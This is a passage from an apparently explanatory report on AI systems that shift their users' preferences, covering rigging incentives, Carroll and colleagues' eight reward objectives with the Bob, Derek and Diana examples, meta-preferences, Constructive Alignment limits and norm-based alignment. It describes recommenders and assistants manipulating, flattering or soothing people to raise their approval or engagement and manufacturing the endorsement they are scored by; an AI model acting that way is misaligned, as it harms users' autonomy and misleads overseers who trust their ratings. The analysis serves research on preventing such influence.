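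Preventing rigging also conflicts with human control. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system plans as though its learning process will never change, so it has no reason to resist if people replace that process. This seems the right priority for a kitchen whose designers may have misjudged the advert.

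### Looking for the effort

An earlier idea of Armstrong's does not require knowing what a person would otherwise have wanted. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* starts from the idea that making someone devoted to one particular goal takes effort, and that a system with slightly different values would direct that effort elsewhere. Because effort is hard to define, the practical test is whether a small change in the system's initial values would greatly change the person's final values.

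The kitchen example shows how the test would work. If the value of salad rises from 3 to 12 and the system can also advertise salad, asking averages 10.5, the pasta advert scores 9 and the salad advert scores 12. A system that used to turn everyone towards pasta now turns everyone towards salad, even though the diners themselves have not changed between the two cases. If the system only asked, half the diners would name pasta and half would name salad either way.

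The test fails if the system can produce what the post calls "yes-men". A diner who has learned to answer "whatever you recommend" will accept pasta under the first set of values and salad under the second. The diner's final attitude is the same both times, so the test doesn't detect the manipulation, although it may be the more thorough kind. It also seems the most relevant to chatbots, since a user who defers to an assistant will approve of almost anything it proposes.

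### When nobody knows the counterfactual

Most of these proposals need an estimate of something that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general identify the effects their method relies on. To check the estimate, researchers would have to observe someone who had experienced all of the system's actions but whose preferences had developed as though it had acted differently. Researchers can simulate such a person, but the accuracy of the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

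Armstrong and Gorman show how a system can work around the missing data. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The player loses, overrates the weapon and buys it. To prevent this, the designers make the system predict purchases as though the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

The remedy works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one. Both opponents teach the player the same skills, so only the changed opinion can explain why the player pays more for the flashy sword. But if the expensive weapon is a mace, the match that changes the player's opinion also teaches the player to use a mace. The system's data never includes a player who has gained the skill without the inflated opinion, so the system can attribute the purchase to skill, which the designers did not hold fixed, and keep arranging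 the same matches.

The researchers who had proposed the remedy agreed that influence could remain as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse, because the system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Armstrong seems right, since the system picks the mace because it sells, and it sells because of the changed opinion. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) similarly warns that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can stand in for another.

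The frozen model of a user has a related weakness. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that developers commonly train such models on past clicks, which depend partly on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks. The second route, through changes in the person, therefore affects the score again, even though the diagram shows no arrow for it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it works out a system's incentives from a causal diagram that someone else has supplied.

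### Influence without a reason

Even a perfect estimate would only make the system indifferent to changing people. Suppose the kitchen already has a reliable record of what each diner wants. It can score 6 whether or not it shows the advert, because the advert no longer hides anything. If a pasta company adds a tenth of a point to its score for each showing, the kitchen will show the advert to everyone, then serve salad to people it has just persuaded to want pasta.

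Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only where the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. The news simulation does not meet this condition, because readers' interests drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random.

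They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this. If opinions shifted there as a by-product of ranking posts by engagement, they would have shifted even without any reward for changing them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore use a broader definition of incentive than the one in this report's kitchen example. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This can be true even when the influence contributes nothing to the score. The definition includes side effects that a diagram leaves out, but someone must again specify what doing nothing would mean.

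### Recent alternatives

Some newer work changes what the system learns or maximises. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes rewarding an AI system for the power people have, instead of for satisfying a particular goal. Such a system has less to gain from making people want things that are easy to provide. But the paper reports that the system could still strategically manipulate people's beliefs where this increases their total power, and leaves open whether that would be undesirable. It also calls for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

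*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. A person tries out actions and gradually discovers which are rewarding, while an observer infers the person's reward function from behaviour alone. The observer only watches, so it cannot steer what it learns. An assistant that also cooked, advised or made recommendations would lose that protection. The paper also assumes that the person's unknown reward function stays fixed, so the observer interprets a change in behaviour as progress towards what the person wanted all along. That interpretation would be wrong for a diner who ordered differently because an advert had changed their tastes.

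## Eight objectives for people whose preferences change

Most work on reward learning assumes that a person has one reward function for a system to discover. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in the 2024 paper that gave the example of Alice's diet, and ask which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve. They compare eight answers and find a fault in each.

### A reward function that the system can change

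Researchers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores that transition. Carroll and colleagues let the person change as well. They add a "cognitive state", which includes anything about the person that affects how they would score the system's actions, and give each cognitive state its own reward function. An action can then change the world, the person or both.

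In this model, any version of a person can score any step, including steps at which the person had different preferences. For example, the Alice who asked for help with her diet can score the burgers that a later Alice enjoys. The model doesn't specify which version's scores count, so designers have to add an objective, a rule for combining the scores into one total.

Carroll and colleagues argue that designers still have to choose an objective if they treat the cognitive state as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. The most natural version of this approach, they say, scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is itself one of the eight objectives. They also prove that once designers have chosen an objective, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process by including the full history in the state. Standard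 training methods therefore still apply, but the proof doesn't show which objective to choose.

A cognitive state can contain beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person at the time. Current methods can't reliably tell a new preference from a new belief or a passing mood. The paper's main example is ambiguous in this way, since someone who becomes a conspiracy theorist has surely changed some beliefs.

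### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step in that example, the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The table gives the points each version of Bob awards. The scores for doing nothing come from a second example that the paper describes as mathematically identical.

| Action | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
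|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Each version gives these scores whatever Bob is like at the time. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he becomes someone who enjoys them.

Suppose the system acts ten times. The original Bob scores the first exposure, because he has not changed yet, and gives it -100 points. The converted Bob scores the other nine and gives each one +100.

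| Preferences used for scoring | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 100 |

A system that maximises Bob's current or final approval will convert him, and one that maximises his initial approval will leave him alone. The converted Bob would give ten steps of inaction −1,000 points, so the initial and converted Bob disagree about the best policy. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every possible version of the person.

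Showing Bob conspiracy theories counts as influence by their definition, because he would have kept his original outlook with an inactive system (one that always does nothing).

### Scoring by current, final or initial preferences

R(v, t) is the number of points that version v of a person gives to what happens at step t. The person is vₜ at step t, v₀ at the start and v_H at the end.

Real-time reward is Σ R(vₜ, t), so each version of the person scores the moments it lives through. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement work roughly this way, and Bob's case shows the danger.

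Real-time reward can even override a unanimous preference. In another of the paper's examples, one version of a person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to an action that changes them, while the changed version gives 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but over ten steps it earns only 50 points. Changing the person at once and acting on them until the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the changed version scores both options higher. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) describes a similar effect in groups, where the best long-run policy often chooses an option that every member likes less.

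Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same to each version of a person. A defender of real-time reward might say that if conversion were so bad, the original Bob would have given it a much lower score. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his scores in response, and the two could keep giving more extreme scores forever.

Final reward is Σ R(v_H, t). The reason for using it is that people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives a system even more freedom to change them. With only one step, converting Bob earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 10. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading all of it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them.

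Initial reward, Σ R(v₀, t), counts only the preferences a person starts with, but a system may still have reason to change later ones. The objective works for Bob if he starts with his original outlook. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it causes lock-in, because the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again, even though he would now give that −100 points.

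Developers come close to optimizing initial reward when they learn a model of someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy it. If users of a therapy chatbot endorse unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging that thinking when the users would otherwise have begun to question it. Relearning the model from time to time may not help, because people whose preferences the system has kept from changing will give the same answers.

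Lock-in can also mean preventing people from discovering new tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who likes delivering finished dishes but would come to like handling onions after trying it. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to stop the player from putting any onions in a pot, even when adding one would improve the score. Under real-time reward, it has a reason to block access to the plates instead, because each dish needs three onions and only one plate, which gives a player who likes handling onions more to enjoy.

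### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it uses for scoring. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and gives each further step as a poet −10 points.

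The original Derek would give those steps a high score, so under initial reward the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him one indefinitely. His change in preferences is a side effect of the career, and the assistant gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues point out that examples like this can make the person's later dissatisfaction arbitrarily large.

Under final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop. When he stops, he gets his old ambition back, and judging by that ambition, he approves of all the time he spent writing, even though he hated it.

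### Scoring by someone the system has not influenced

Designers could instead score by natural drift, as the 2022 penalty on preference shifts does in part. If nₜ is the person as they would have been at step t with an inactive system, the natural-drift reward is Σ E[R(nₜ, t)], where E averages over the ways the person might have developed. This objective lets preferences develop, so it avoids the simplest kind of lock-in. But it doesn't protect Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone, and that version of him would still approve of the career he now can't stand.

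Constrained real-time reward goes further by maximising Σ R(vₜ, t) only over policies under which the person's cognitive states develop exactly as they would with an inactive system. This rules out influence by definition, which removes most of the reason for having a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

A designer who is confident that one version of a person is the right judge could use privileged reward, Σ R(v*, t), where v* is that version, such as the person free of cognitive biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" similarly appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can interview such an idealised person, and someone has to decide what the ideal is. A privileged version can also favour policies that change people into someone else, as the ambitious Derek does.

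Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores may not be enough to identify the right version of a person. In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she is energised. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. If they are right, no rule that uses only the scores can give the right answer in both cases.

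### Changes that every version would accept

ParetoUD is the paper's own attempt to allow good influence without saying which version is right. It has two conditions:

- Every version that the person could become must give the policy at least as many points in total as it gives to an inactive system. Carroll and colleagues call this "unambiguous desirability", the UD in the name.
- Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the others.

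The first condition comes from game theory, where a deal should leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed out of it. It has the advantage of not requiring anyone to compare points between different versions of a person.

The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided, cook and teacher selves all think that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one. The paper suggests that the system could break such ties arbitrarily, but a career is a serious decision to leave to chance.

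ParetoUD allows only inaction for Bob, because a single exposure would lower the original Bob's ten-step total from 100 to −10. Every version of a person that any policy could bring about has the same veto, including versions that the system could create only by manipulation. A system with many ways to change people therefore faces many possible vetoes.

ParetoUD also protects whatever designers count as inaction. Suppose Bob's feed already shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and the designers count that feed as inaction. The converted Bob gives it 1,000 points, the maximum, so he would veto every alternative. Inaction is much easier to define for an optional assistant than for a feed that has to show something.

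ParetoUD also fails to exclude some questionable kinds of influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. A system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, although his score by his current preferences falls from −1 to −5, mainly because of the anxiety. Every version of Charlie prefers that he drink two units rather than one. Each version evaluates both outcomes with its own level of anxiety, so the increase in anxiety never counts against the policy. The paper marks this result as hard to assess.

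### Short and long planning horizons

Myopic reward counts only R(vₜ, t) for the next step, so a system maximizing it can't plan to raise its later scores by changing the people who give them. Krueger and colleagues favoured short horizons for this reason, but Farquhar and colleagues gave examples in which a system has an incentive to influence people even when it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the planning horizon.

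A system with a short horizon can't influence people in ways that take many steps. If teaching someone a complicated idea takes 20 steps, a system trained over 10 can't learn what happens afterwards.

When the horizon is short, influencing a person can also earn less reward than leaving them alone. Under real-time reward, always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns 100H − 200 points over H steps, while doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing is therefore better over two steps, by 20 points to 0, but converting him is better over three or more.

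But a short horizon can leave out the harms of influence. Users may click on a misleading headline more readily than on ordinary news, then become disillusioned and value later recommendations less. A recommender optimized only for the next step shows the clickbait, while one optimized over a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons, but add that longer horizons could also reward other kinds of influence, such as getting people into addictive habits.

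The incentive to influence people may have no simple relationship to the horizon. In one of the appendix's constructed examples, a system earns 1 point a step for leaving a person alone. If it changes the person, it loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero. Changing the person is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

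The paper proves a theorem about long horizons for people with only two possible versions, where the change from one to the other is certain and irreversible. Suppose each version scores its own moments, and the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person. Any loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain recurs, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

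Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. If he gave the first exposure −1,000 points instead of −100, converting him would still increase total real-time reward over 13 or more steps. Stronger objections from the original Bob would only raise that number of steps.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything that followed in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly releases such a system and retrains it on the results, and its predictions become accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session. They leave open how strong this effect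 is in practice, because real predictions contain errors and users also change for other reasons.

Later work has tried to keep the safety of a short horizon without making systems short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) trains a system to maximise its reward only for the next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead. The system doesn't learn from what happens later, so training can't teach it that an odd first move leads to more reward several steps later. This should help against gradual influence, but not against a single reply that flatters or misleads the overseer.

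### How the eight objectives compare

The table summarises the best policies the paper reports. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

| Objective | Bob, starting with his original outlook | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
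| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural drift | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |
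| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Initial and natural-drift reward, which seem the most respectful of users, do worst on clickbait. Both keep using the preferences of a user who still trusts the headlines, so their scores don't reflect the real user's disillusionment. Real-time reward, which does very badly with Bob, nearly solves the problem because its scores reflect people's unhappiness when it develops.

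Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a bad result in all three examples, and they do so by always choosing inaction. They also choose inaction with Diana, so they never nudge her off the couch.

### What toy examples can prove

The paper argues against the eight objectives with counterexamples. A single counterexample, even one with invented numbers, is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every case. But counterexamples like these can't show how often such cases arise among real users, or that every other possible objective would also fail. The paper concludes only that a straightforward solution "may not exist".

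The general conclusion drawn from comparing Bob and Diana depends on what the scores leave out. In the model, people can score the system's actions, but they can score the change from one version of themselves to another only indirectly. If they could score that change directly, the original Bob could reject becoming a conspiracy theorist while the tired Diana could welcome becoming energetic, and the two cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues list this lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation. Adding them would weaken the argument from identical scores, though a system might still change people's meta-preferences.

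The model also assumes that designers know every version's reward function and how each action would change the person. This is very unrealistic, but it strengthens the negative result, because better data about people would not remove the disagreement between the two Bobs.

It is harder to say which real systems the eight objectives describe. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles the final reward objective if each word counts as a step, and the myopic reward objective if each reply does. Carroll and colleagues say that such comparisons rest on many simplifications. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users provide more direct evidence that training on feedback can lead to manipulation.

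Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That hope seems reasonable for an assistant that helps with one task at a time, but it is less reassuring for a recommender that makes millions of small choices, few of which anyone will examine.

Later authors have mostly extended the problem. Tomašev and colleagues extend it from one user to a whole population. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) applies it to people who form emotional bonds with AI systems, and argues that these bonds shape both what people want and how they judge what they get.

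*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which judgements an AI system should follow when people's moral judgements vary over time. Its answer depends on why they vary. If people's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow those later decisions. If their preferences are still forming, researchers should present them with more cases before aligning anything to their preferences. The eight objectives can't make this distinction because none of them takes the reason for a change into account.

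Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD more directly. They argue that requiring robustness reduces alignment to "triviality" unless designers also have some way to evaluate how preferences change. This criticism fits Bob's case, where the only acceptable system does nothing, but it fits Taylor's less well, because there ParetoUD lets a system do some good without anyone having to decide which career is better.

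## Judging how a preference change came about

A score could record how people came to agree with a system as well as how closely they agree. Someone can come to want something through practice, reflection or a month of misleading headlines, and a survey taken afterwards may give the same result in each case. Several researchers therefore propose judging how the change happened.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

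Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. An aligned system should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it usually describes an institution's procedures rather than the merits of its decisions. The procedure matters here because a change in a person's values also changes the standard by which they would judge the result.

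In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel sleeps through part of a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. For Ammann, the difference between these two cases is how far each person directed the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley picks up a love of jazz from videos that a recommender kept showing. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for a new interest, and the recommender served its owner's commercial aims. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

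The account is therefore least decisive about recommenders, the case where a score most needs it. It can also be too strict, because some people want to give up the ability to turn back. A gambler might choose a clinic because it is hard to leave. Ammann accepts that the criterion will exclude some good changes and prefers this to the risk of allowing much worse ones. Ammann also calls the account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education, where the person being changed often has little control.

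### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin look instead to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure, while another may be happy to enjoy the same film. A log of clicks is identical for both viewers, so a recommender can't learn from it which of them would welcome having that taste strengthened.

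People also have preferences about what they will want in future, such as the wish to like mushrooms. Someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. People also care how their preferences change. Someone who would like to enjoy mushrooms might welcome cooking lessons but resent covert advertising. Franklin and colleagues argue that even a preference the person is glad to have can come about in an unacceptable way. Telling people about the method doesn't necessarily make it acceptable. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the method works.

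One proposed remedy is for a recommender to predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. Platforms could share these inferences fairly easily, but asking permission requires predicting how individual people's preferences will change, which nobody has shown can be done reliably.

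Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could exploit a loophole by first changing someone's meta-preferences and then honestly obtaining their permission. They don't know how easy this would be, but argue that meta-preferences are fairly stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness may change both. Alice's assistant changed her meta-preferences as well as what she ate.

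Recording people's meta-preferences before they use a system would close the loophole, but it could hold them to wishes they have since outgrown for good reasons. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong preference. For example, a vague wish to appreciate opera would be a poor reason to fill someone's feed with it if they strongly prefer other music.

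### Limits on changing a person

Constructive Alignment, proposed by Kanwal and Tran, limits how a system may change people. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. For example, Alice might crave a burger, plan to have salad, think of herself as someone who keeps promises, and value health. The system tries to improve her real well-being, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that stay within five limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences and would have designers set them, whereas Ashton and Franklin want to learn each user's own meta-preferences.

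"Inner coherence" limits conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the person's preferences in all four layers at step t, and sₜ is their situation and beliefs. D measures how far the layers disagree about what to do, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers allow.

"Reflective endorsement" limits regret:

R(τ, θ_T) ≤ ε′

τ is everything that happened, including the changes in the person, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. R is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative, and ε′ is the most regret allowed.

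The other three limits cover influence, factual error and freedom of choice:

- "Bounded influence" caps how far preferences may move from a baseline.
- "Epistemic integrity" requires that people's factual errors, in any belief that affects their preferences, are not expected to grow. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements.
- "Empowerment under uncertainty" requires a system to keep more of a person's options open the less sure it is of what they want.

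The coherence limit has a weakness that shows up in a simple example. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring D with, for example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1 in bits. Suppose Alice's cravings would have her choose a burger 90% of the time and her values only 10%, which gives a divergence of 0.53. If an assistant encourages her to eat well through ten meals and her cravings persist, the conflict adds up to 5.3, with every meal weighted equally. If it instead soothes her after the first meal until her values favour the burger as strongly as her cravings do, the total stays at 0.53. A limit of 3 would allow the soothing assistant and forbid the encouraging one.

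The divergence is symmetric, like the conflict values in Kierans and colleagues' misalignment score, so it doesn't show which layer changed to match the other. Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer that the lower layer change, though the formula doesn't require it. In their example, someone works to support their family but works so much that the family suffers, and the remedy is to revise the goal about work.

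### Approval that the system produced

A more serious problem with the endorsement rule is that the system may have shaped the preferences used to judge it. If a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he has no regrets, because no alternative would have scored higher by his new preferences. If it leaves him alone, the original Bob has no regrets either, so both policies pass. The choice then depends on the system's estimate of Bob's well-being. If that estimate relies on his feedback, converting him will look better, because the converted Bob gives higher ratings.

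So the other limits have to block manufactured approval, and in Bob's case they probably would. Conspiracy theories increase his factual errors, and his preferences end up far from those he would have had if left alone.

Alice is harder to protect. Her assistant could soothe her without telling her anything false. Her inner conflict falls, she approves of the result, and the more consistently she approves, the less uncertain the system is about what she wants. Only the cap on influence still clearly protects her. In the version that Kanwal and Tran published in February 2026, it has two parts:

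Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under the baseline.

The first part limits how far preferences can move from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. If δ is 0.1 and Alice moves away by 0.01 a week, she reaches the cap after ten weeks and can go no further, however slowly. A speed limit would have to compare each week's preferences with the previous week's. The second part counts a change every week for as long as it lasts, so a lasting shift of 0.05 uses up a budget of 5 in 100 weeks, even if nothing else changes.

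These rules would prevent much of the soothing, but they would also prevent Daniel from coming to love jazz with an AI system's help. The formula also compares expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a feed were equally likely to push someone far to the left or just as far to the right, their expected position would not change and the measured influence would be zero.

Endorsement would be better evidence if researchers asked for it at different times. Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a longer period as an alternative, which could include Alice's view from when she still objected. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that people can't properly understand why they have a preference if they were unaware of the process that produced it. Researchers could therefore also tell Alice that training had rewarded her assistant for soothing her,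 then ask whether she still approves. If she doesn't, her earlier approval was weak evidence, but continued approval is harder to interpret, because she may also have stopped caring whether her assistant was trained to soothe her.

### Whether anyone can measure the limits

Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch. They leave open how to separate the layers, which distances to use, where to set the limits and which baseline to choose.

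Factual error is probably the easiest of these to measure. Researchers can quiz people before and after they use a system and compare their results with those of a control group. The control group matters because the limit as written compares people only with themselves at the previous step. If Alice picked up a health myth from a friend, her errors would grow, and the assistant would break the limit unless it corrected her.

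Where companies or researchers can run trials, they can also measure influence on average preferences. The experiment on X measured it for political opinions, with the chronological feed as the baseline. But neither the trial nor the formula determines what size of shift is too large.

Inner conflict and regret are harder to measure, as researchers mostly have to ask people about them. Researchers could also have people choose one lunch for today and another for next week. People often plan to be patient and then reverse their choice when the time comes, so a large gap between the two choices would suggest that their cravings conflict with their plans. This test would cover at most two of the four layers.

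### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. When people change because they have learned something, a system can serve their better-informed preferences. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to bad circumstances. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, so preferences alone can't settle which set to serve.

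The group proposes aligning each system with norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person values and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it refuses to harm others.

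The group points out that common training methods already do something like this. When developers ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, they are asking whether it meets a standard, not whether the rater personally wants it. The standard is the target, and the ratings are evidence of whether a reply meets it.

In Alice's case, assessors who had never used her assistant could read its records and decide whether a good assistant, asked to refuse requests for unhealthy food, would have soothed her instead. Her contentment would count as evidence, but making her more content wouldn't automatically raise the score.

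The assessors would still need to know what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Ammann, say that a good assistant allows change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection, volition or drift. Their approach specifies who should judge whether a change is legitimate, but leaves much of what makes it legitimate open.

Their answer to "who" is everyone with a stake in the system. These people should negotiate its norms under fair conditions, ideally settling on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Where no agreement exists, the system could follow norms that people would accept. This is more practical than consulting everyone about everything, but somebody has to predict what people would accept, and a developer might predict norms that suit its product.

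Agreed norms can shift too. If people get used to chatbots that discourage them from seeing friends, they may stop regarding this as a fault, and the chatbots' compliance scores will rise although their behaviour hasn't changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve and suggest that these systems might help people negotiate new norms, which would give the systems some influence over the standards they are judged by.

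A norm is still harder to shift than one user's preferences, because many people have to change their minds and revising a written norm can leave a dated record that critics can examine. That protection is weaker when the people who set the norm all use the same few assistants.

### Holding people to outdated values

Refusing to update has its own risks. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, users rely on their assistants less as the gap between their values and the assistant's estimate of those values grows. But a user and an assistant can fall behind society together, and then the user sees little reason to leave. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

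By the model's formulas, users rely on their assistants 99.8% of the time if society moves steadily by 0.002 a step and the other rates stay at their defaults. This holds even when a strong pull towards their past values leaves users far behind society. In the model, flattery makes this trap harder to escape because it hides part of the gap between the user and the estimate.

In an extension of the model, society's norms also follow its members' values at a rate κ. If v₀ is the speed at which norms would move because of outside changes alone, they actually move at

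v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where w is how fast users learn from society, α is the strength of the assistants' pull, and λ is how fast the assistants update. With w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and κ set to 0.05 for illustration, norms move at half the outside speed when assistants exert no pull, and at a seventh of it when the pull is 0.5. So assistants that hold individuals to old values can also slow the norms by which people would judge those assistants.

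Raising the assistant's update rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag of a user under a pull of 0.5 by two thirds. But faster updating also makes the assistant quicker to adopt any preference that it has itself produced. Another proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever a user falls behind society. In practice this would require knowing which values suit current conditions, which the model takes as given.

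The model also assumes that society is moving in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights. A rule for updating therefore needs a way to decide which changes to accept, and one possible way is to judge how they came about.

### A tutor and a shop

Two invented cases show what the tests can do. In the first, a pupil signs up for physics lessons with an AI tutor, hoping to become interested in the subject. The tutor explains ideas accurately and sets experiments, and after three months the pupil's interest has risen from 2 to 7 on a ten-point scale. In the second, a shopper who is trying to save money buys running shoes online. The shop's AI system then sends daily alerts that falsely warn of low stock and are hard to turn off. After three months, the shopper's desire for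 limited-edition trainers has also risen from 2 to 7. Both people are pleased with their new enthusiasm and give the systems the highest rating.

| Test | Tutor | Shop | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 5 points | 5 points | No |
| Approval at the end | Pleased | Pleased | No |
| Inner conflict | Fits the wish to learn | Conflicts with the wish to save | Yes, while the shopper still wants to save |
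| Factual error | Falls | Rises | Yes |
| Meta-preference at the start | Wanted the interest | Did not want the craving | Yes |
| Acceptable method | Explanation and practice | False urgency | Yes |
| Ability to stop | Easy | Hard | Yes |
| Norms of the role | Good teaching | Deceptive selling | Yes |

The two tests that fail are the easiest to quantify. Many companies already collect data for one of them, approval at the end.

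The cases are harder to tell apart if the shop's warnings are true, the alerts are easy to turn off, and the shopper eventually loses interest in saving. Factual error, inner conflict and the ability to stop no longer distinguish them. The norms of selling may not either, since they allow a lot of persuasion. The remaining differences are that the shopper didn't want the craving at the start and might still object to daily alerts as a method.

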